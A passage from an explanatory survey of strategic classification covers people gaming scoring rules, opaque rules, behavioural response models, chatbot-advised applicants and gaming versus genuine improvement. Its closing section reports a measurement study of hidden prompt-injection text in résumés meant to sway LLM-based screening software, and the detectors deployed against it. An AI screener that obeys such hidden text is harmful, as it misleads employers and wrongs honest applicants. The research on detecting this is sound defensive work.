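Few institutions can pay 1,500 people to manipulate their features for months. In a later online appendix to the paper, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) compare the manipulation costs measured in the experiment with answers to hypothetical survey questions. For seven behaviours that the rules used, the survey answers implied costs within a factor of 1.6 of one another, while the measured costs differed by a factor of about 100. People seem to be poor judges of which behaviours are easy to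 change.

The survey costs were still somewhat useful. With the income rule disclosed, the cost model fitted to the experiment predicted an error of $3.88 for the standard rule, $3.64 for a robust rule based on the survey, and $3.59 for one based on the experiment. It predicted no gain from the survey-based rule for intelligence. But this model had overstated the harm to the standard rule, and nobody deployed the survey-based rules.

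A simulation in an earlier version of the paper, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), tested the robust rule with a bad cost estimate. Once people manipulated, the standard rule had a squared error of 3,961, while the robust rule had an error of 1.9 with the right costs and 10.8 with costs that were twice too high and ignored all interactions between behaviours. Two rounds of retraining reduced the 10.8 to 2.5, whereas the first retraining from the standard rule left an error of 626. The researchers chose the simulation's settings to make the standard rule fail, so the ratios between these errors mean little, but a rough cost estimate may be a good starting point for retraining. Smooth payments help because a small error in the cost changes behaviour only slightly. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld proved that with a hard threshold, such an error can change the classification of half the population.

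### When people have to guess the rule

In the Kenyan experiment, some participants saw the formula and a calculator for their earnings, while others learned only which characteristic the app was predicting. When the formula was secret, 61% of the estimated changes in behaviour went against the incentives, compared with 26% when it was public. In the income challenge, participants who had not seen the formula made fewer calls and sent more texts on average, the opposite of what it rewarded, though these particular changes could be due to chance.

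The assumption that people best-respond to the published rule therefore poorly describes people who haven't seen it. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021, *Strategic Classification in the Dark*) study a learner who hides the classifier while people try to infer it from past decisions. They define the price of opacity as the error of a strategy-robust classifier when people must guess the classifier, minus its error when they know it, and give conditions under which this difference is positive.

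The exam example shows how secrecy can hurt a college that has set its threshold for informed applicants. A threshold of 7 works only because qualified applicants with scores between 5 and 7 raise their scores to it. If the college hides the threshold and applicants guess 6, they all stay below 7 and the error is 20%. If they guess 7.5, those between 5 and 5.5 give up, and the error is 5%.

In Nairobi, secrecy lowered the error of both rules. The two results are compatible because the payment rules could be accurate without anyone manipulating, whereas the exam threshold is accurate only if people do. Institutions that raise their threshold to offset gaming stand to lose the most accuracy when people don't know where it is.

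In *Bayesian Strategic Classification*, Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues (2024) assume that people share a prior, a set of probabilities for the classifiers that the learner might be using. The learner can release true but incomplete information. Suppose the college uses a threshold of 7 and applicants think that 7 and 9 are equally likely. They expect reaching 7 to bring only a one-in-two chance of admission, worth 1 instead of 2, so applicants between 5 and 6 don't try, and the college wrongly rejects 10% of all applicants. If it announces that the threshold is not 9, these applicants all raise their scores to 7 and the error disappears. Cohen and colleagues prove that releasing information can raise accuracy in this way, although it also makes manipulation easier. They also show that finding a best response under such uncertainty is computationally intractable in general, which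 makes it doubtful that real people do it. In *Partial Fairness Awareness*, people update such probabilities after each decision, but they are uncertain only about which fairness constraint the learner applies.

Secrecy may not last either. The Nairobi experiment was designed so that nobody had to guess a rule they had already seen. Real borrowers have more time than the participants did, and more to gain. Björkegren and colleagues cite a press report of a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to study a digital lender's approvals for several months, then took $30,000 in one day.

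### What exact best responses imply

Even people who know the rule may not respond to it exactly. Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021), in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, argue that the standard assumption that they do is implausible and leads to fragile conclusions.

If people responded exactly as the models assume, scores would cluster at the threshold, as they do on the exam, with a gap just below it. Jagadeesan and colleagues' first objection is that real populations often show no such jumps.

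Their second objection is that stable points disappear as soon as any positive share of people fails to respond perfectly. On the exam, every threshold from 6 to 7 is stable if everyone manipulates. But if 1% of applicants always present their true scores, a college with its threshold at 6 sees a few honest applicants between 5 and 6, all qualified, and nobody else in that range. Lowering the threshold to 5 admits them without adding errors on the current data, so the college lowers it, and the threshold starts climbing from 5 to 6 again. The same argument applies to every threshold above 6, and below 6 the college always gains by rejecting the cluster. With smooth responses, by contrast, people who never respond make it easier for retraining to converge.

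Assuming that people respond exactly also leads to the highest social burden within a broad class of behavioural assumptions. If applicants will raise their scores by at most 2 points to get in, a college that expects all of them to raise their scores by the full 2 points sets its threshold at 7. A college that expects weaker manipulation sets a lower threshold.

Their alternative is noisy response, in which each person responds to a slightly distorted version of the classifier. Suppose applicants misjudge the exam threshold by a random amount with a standard deviation of half a point. Half of those who need to raise their scores now underestimate the threshold and fall short, and some others overestimate it and give up.

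| Published threshold | Error with exact responses | Error with noisy responses |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 8% |
| 7 | 0% | 12% |

With this noise, the best threshold is 5, and it imposes no burden on qualified applicants. But this result depends on applicants not knowing that their guesses of the threshold are noisy. If they all aimed one point above their guess for safety, almost everyone who moved would get in, fewer would be able to move far enough, and the best threshold would be about 6. A learner therefore needs to know how people allow for their mistakes, as well as that they make them.

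### Biases instead of random noise

Some human errors are systematic, so they don't average out as random errors do. In user studies, Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2025) found signs that people misjudge how much weight a classifier gives each feature. They showed in theory that such biases can help or harm the institution using the classifier.

Lv, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rational Illusion*, build a response model on prospect theory, a description of risky choice from behavioural economics. A person who believes that presenting x' gives a probability p of acceptance assigns it the value

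w(p) · (1 − r)^α − κ · w(1 − p) · r^β − κ · λ · c(x, x')^β

Three biases enter this formula:

- Loss aversion: κ is above 1, so rejection and effort weigh more than an equally large gain. The experiments mostly set it to 2.25.
- Distorted probabilities: w exaggerates small chances and plays down large ones. At the default setting, a 5% chance counts as about 11% and an 80% chance as about 68%.
- A personal reference point: r is the person's rough idea of how close she already is to acceptance, rounded to steps such as 0.2 or 0.8. People near acceptance feel rejection mainly as a loss.

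The exponents α and β, 0.8 and 0.7 by default, make each further unit of gain, loss or effort count for less.

With λ = ½ and a cost of 1 per exam point, a rational applicant would climb up to 2 points. If reaching the threshold makes acceptance certain, the formula gives a limit of about 2.6 points for an applicant with r = 0.8 and 1.6 points for one with r = 0.2. Applicants who feel far from success give up sooner than a rational applicant would, and those who feel close go further. A college that expects everyone to climb 2 points then rejects some qualified people who never tried, which Lv and colleagues call over-defence.

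The opposite mistake is under-defence, where people manipulate more than the learner expected. Lv and colleagues describe this as overshooting the rational endpoint. With a simple threshold, the harm comes from unqualified people who spend more effort to reach it than acceptance is worth to them, such as an applicant with r = 0.8 who moves up 2.5 points. Going further past the threshold is harmless because it doesn't change the verdict. Loss aversion is used to explain both mistakes, as a dislike of effort in one and a fear of rejection in the other, so a learner can't determine from the theory alone which way to adjust.

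The learner trains a logistic regression on the features that simulated people would present under this formula. When the test population had the same kinds of bias, this classifier was 9 to 13 percentage points more accurate on all six data sets than one trained for rational people. When the test population was rational, it was about 1 point more accurate on three data sets and 1 to 3 points less accurate on the others. In a separate test, leaving out any one of the three biases lowered accuracy by 1 to 1.5 points.

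Since formulas generated all of this behaviour, the results show that training on the right model of people helps, but not that prospect theory is that model. Loss aversion suggests that a penalty should move people more than an equal reward, but in the Nairobi data it moved them less. That isn't a clean test, because avoiding the penalties meant doing less of something, and someone who sends few texts can't cut down by much. Lv and colleagues propose estimating the parameters from pairs of original and altered features, but most institutions never see such pairs.

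### People who ask a chatbot

Applicants increasingly get help from language models. Xie, Rauch and Zhang (2025), in *How Strategic Agents Respond*, asked three commercial models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, to advise 1,000 simulated people in each of five settings. Each model received the person's features and the kind of decision, but not the classifier, and returned only an amount of effort for each feature. The simulated people followed the advice exactly. The comparison was a formula based on the usual best response, with quadratic costs and knowledge of the classifier. The entries are average increases in a score from 0 to 1.

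| Setting | Formula | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 0.273 | 0.212 | 0.160 | 0.312 |
| Personal income | 0.023 | 0.017 | 0.017 | 0.014 |
| Law school | 0.081 | 0.072 | 0.078 | 0.083 |
| Loan approval | 0.095 | 0.010 | 0.007 | 0.002 |
| Public assistance | 0.215 | 0.219 | 0.220 | 0.179 |

In four settings, the advice raised scores by amounts of the same order as the formula did, and sometimes by more. Xie and colleagues attribute the higher scores to the possibility that a model without access to the scoring function may recommend more effort than the result is worth. They conclude that the standard formula is a reasonable approximation of advised behaviour on average.

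Loan approval doesn't fit that conclusion. The formula assigned most of the effort to increasing the number of real-estate loans, which the classifier happened to reward. GPT-5 assigned almost none to that and advised people to reduce their debts, use less of their available credit and earn more. This sensible advice barely changed the score. A bank that raised its threshold to cancel the formula's gain of 0.095 would turn away many qualified applicants who had followed GPT-5's advice and gained only 0.002.

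The formula also gives everyone the same plan, while the language models gave different people different plans and usually spread the effort over more features. Methods that cancel manipulation by moving the boundary need everyone's score to rise by the same maximum amount. Advice that varies from person to person undermines these methods even when its average effect matches the formula. The study dates from 2025, and newer models may be better at inferring what a classifier rewards, which would bring advised applicants closer to the textbook response. The study also does not show how closely real people follow such advice.

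### When a change is a real improvement

The loan advice raises another problem, because a borrower who follows it may become more likely to repay. Suppose two borrowers each report 5,000 less debt than before. One has paid it off, and the other has moved it to a relative's credit card. The bank sees the same change in both records, and the standard model treats both as gaming, even though the first borrower has become a better risk and the second has not.

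A learner who wants to reward improvement has to know which features affect the outcome. In *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, Miller, Milli and Hardt (2020) prove that any procedure for designing classifiers that encourage improvement must also solve a non-trivial causal inference problem.

The early example of household books shows why. Reading the books may make children do better at school, or educated parents may both buy more books and help with homework, while the books themselves have no effect. Both explanations can produce exactly the same records, so a school can't tell from old records, however many it has, what will happen if it rewards owning books. In the first case it will get better pupils, and in the second, families will just own more books.

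Experiments can distinguish gaming from real improvement. In *Causal Strategic Linear Regression*, Shavit, Edelman and Axelrod (2020) let the learner try a sequence of rules, each acting as an intervention, and observe how people respond and what happens to their outcomes. If a college gives essays more weight for a year and the students who worked on their essays do no better afterwards, essay practice was probably gaming. For linear models, the paper gives separate efficient algorithms for predicting outcomes after people respond, improving those outcomes, and recovering the true effect of each feature.

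*Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* avoids experiments by assuming that the link between features and outcomes in the old data still holds after people change their features. Under this assumption, someone who moves from x to x' becomes as likely to be qualified as people who had x' all along.

Suppose an exam applicant's probability of being qualified is a tenth of her score, and raising her score makes her more likely to be qualified, so going from 6 to 7 raises the probability from 60% to 70%. With the strategy-blind threshold of 5, applicants who start between 3 and 5 raise their scores to 5, which gives them a 50% chance of being qualified, and the overall error is 27%. With a threshold of 7, applicants who start between 5 and 7 raise their scores to 7, and the error is 23%. If raising their scores did not make applicants any more likely to be qualified, the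 errors would be 29% and 25%.

The paper proves that this ranking holds whenever its assumptions do, including linear classifiers and a fixed cost per unit for raising each feature. The classifier that is best against pure gaming never does worse than the strategy-blind one, even when the changes are real improvements. The ranking also holds for a mix of gaming and improvement if the same share of every gain in qualification is genuine, because the error is then a weighted average of the errors in the two pure cases. If only accuracy matters, a learner who can't tell gaming from improvement therefore has some reason to prepare for gaming.

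The paper also trains a classifier directly for the case where people improve, using estimated probabilities that they are qualified. The entries are error rates in per cent after people have responded and their labels have changed.

| Data set | Ordinary SVM | Trained against gaming | Trained for gaming and improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 62.4 | 15.5 | 15.8 |
| HELOC | 38.9 | 32.5 | 22.0 |
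| Law School | 5.3 | 30.1 | 4.7 |
| ACS Income | 40.6 | 19.5 | 6.4 |
| Synthetic | 36.6 | 21.1 | 6.3 |

The new method had the lowest error on four of the five datasets. On the income data, 2,310 of the 2,640 people who changed their features under the new method went from unqualified to qualified, compared with 1,330 of 4,091 under the SVM. On Law School, training against gaming did far worse than ignoring it. This shows that a trained classifier can perform well below the best possible one, and it is consistent with the theorem, which compares only the best possible classifiers. The first two methods used class weights on Adult and Law School to handle very uneven labels, so the results on those datasets are less comparable.

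All of these gains depend on the correlations in the old data being causal. The probabilities of improvement came from a logistic regression fitted to existing records, so the simulated people improved exactly as the method assumed. In the books example, the same procedure would count every book purchase as progress at school.

### Manipulation that costs almost nothing

The usual cost functions treat large changes as difficult, which isn't true of some real manipulation. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, searched 196,682 résumés from the recruitment company hireEZ for hidden text meant to influence screening software, and found it in about 1%. The share rose noticeably in 2024 and fell slightly in the most recent year, but the number of such résumés kept growing because applications increased. More than 90%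 of the hidden passages contained no explicit instructions to the software.

Hidden text takes about the same effort whether it claims one extra skill or twenty, so no norm-based cost describes it. A manipulation graph could describe it, with arrows from each applicant to almost every stronger one. If everyone best-responded along those arrows, every résumé the software received would look perfect, and no classifier could do better than treating all applicants alike. Only about 1% of résumés contain hidden text, so something other than effort must hold the other applicants back. It could be honesty, fear of discovery or not having thought of it, none of which appears in the standard model.

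These people also call for a different defence. Suppose that 1% of exam applicants could present any score they liked and the rest behaved as usual. A threshold of 7 would wrongly admit the unqualified half of that 1%, an error of 0.5%. Raising the threshold wouldn't keep them out, but it would reject qualified applicants among the other 99%. Checking documents for hidden text targets the manipulation itself, and hireEZ has added the researchers' detectors to its systems. The 1% figure covers only hidden text, so it doesn't measure how many applicants exaggerate in visible text.
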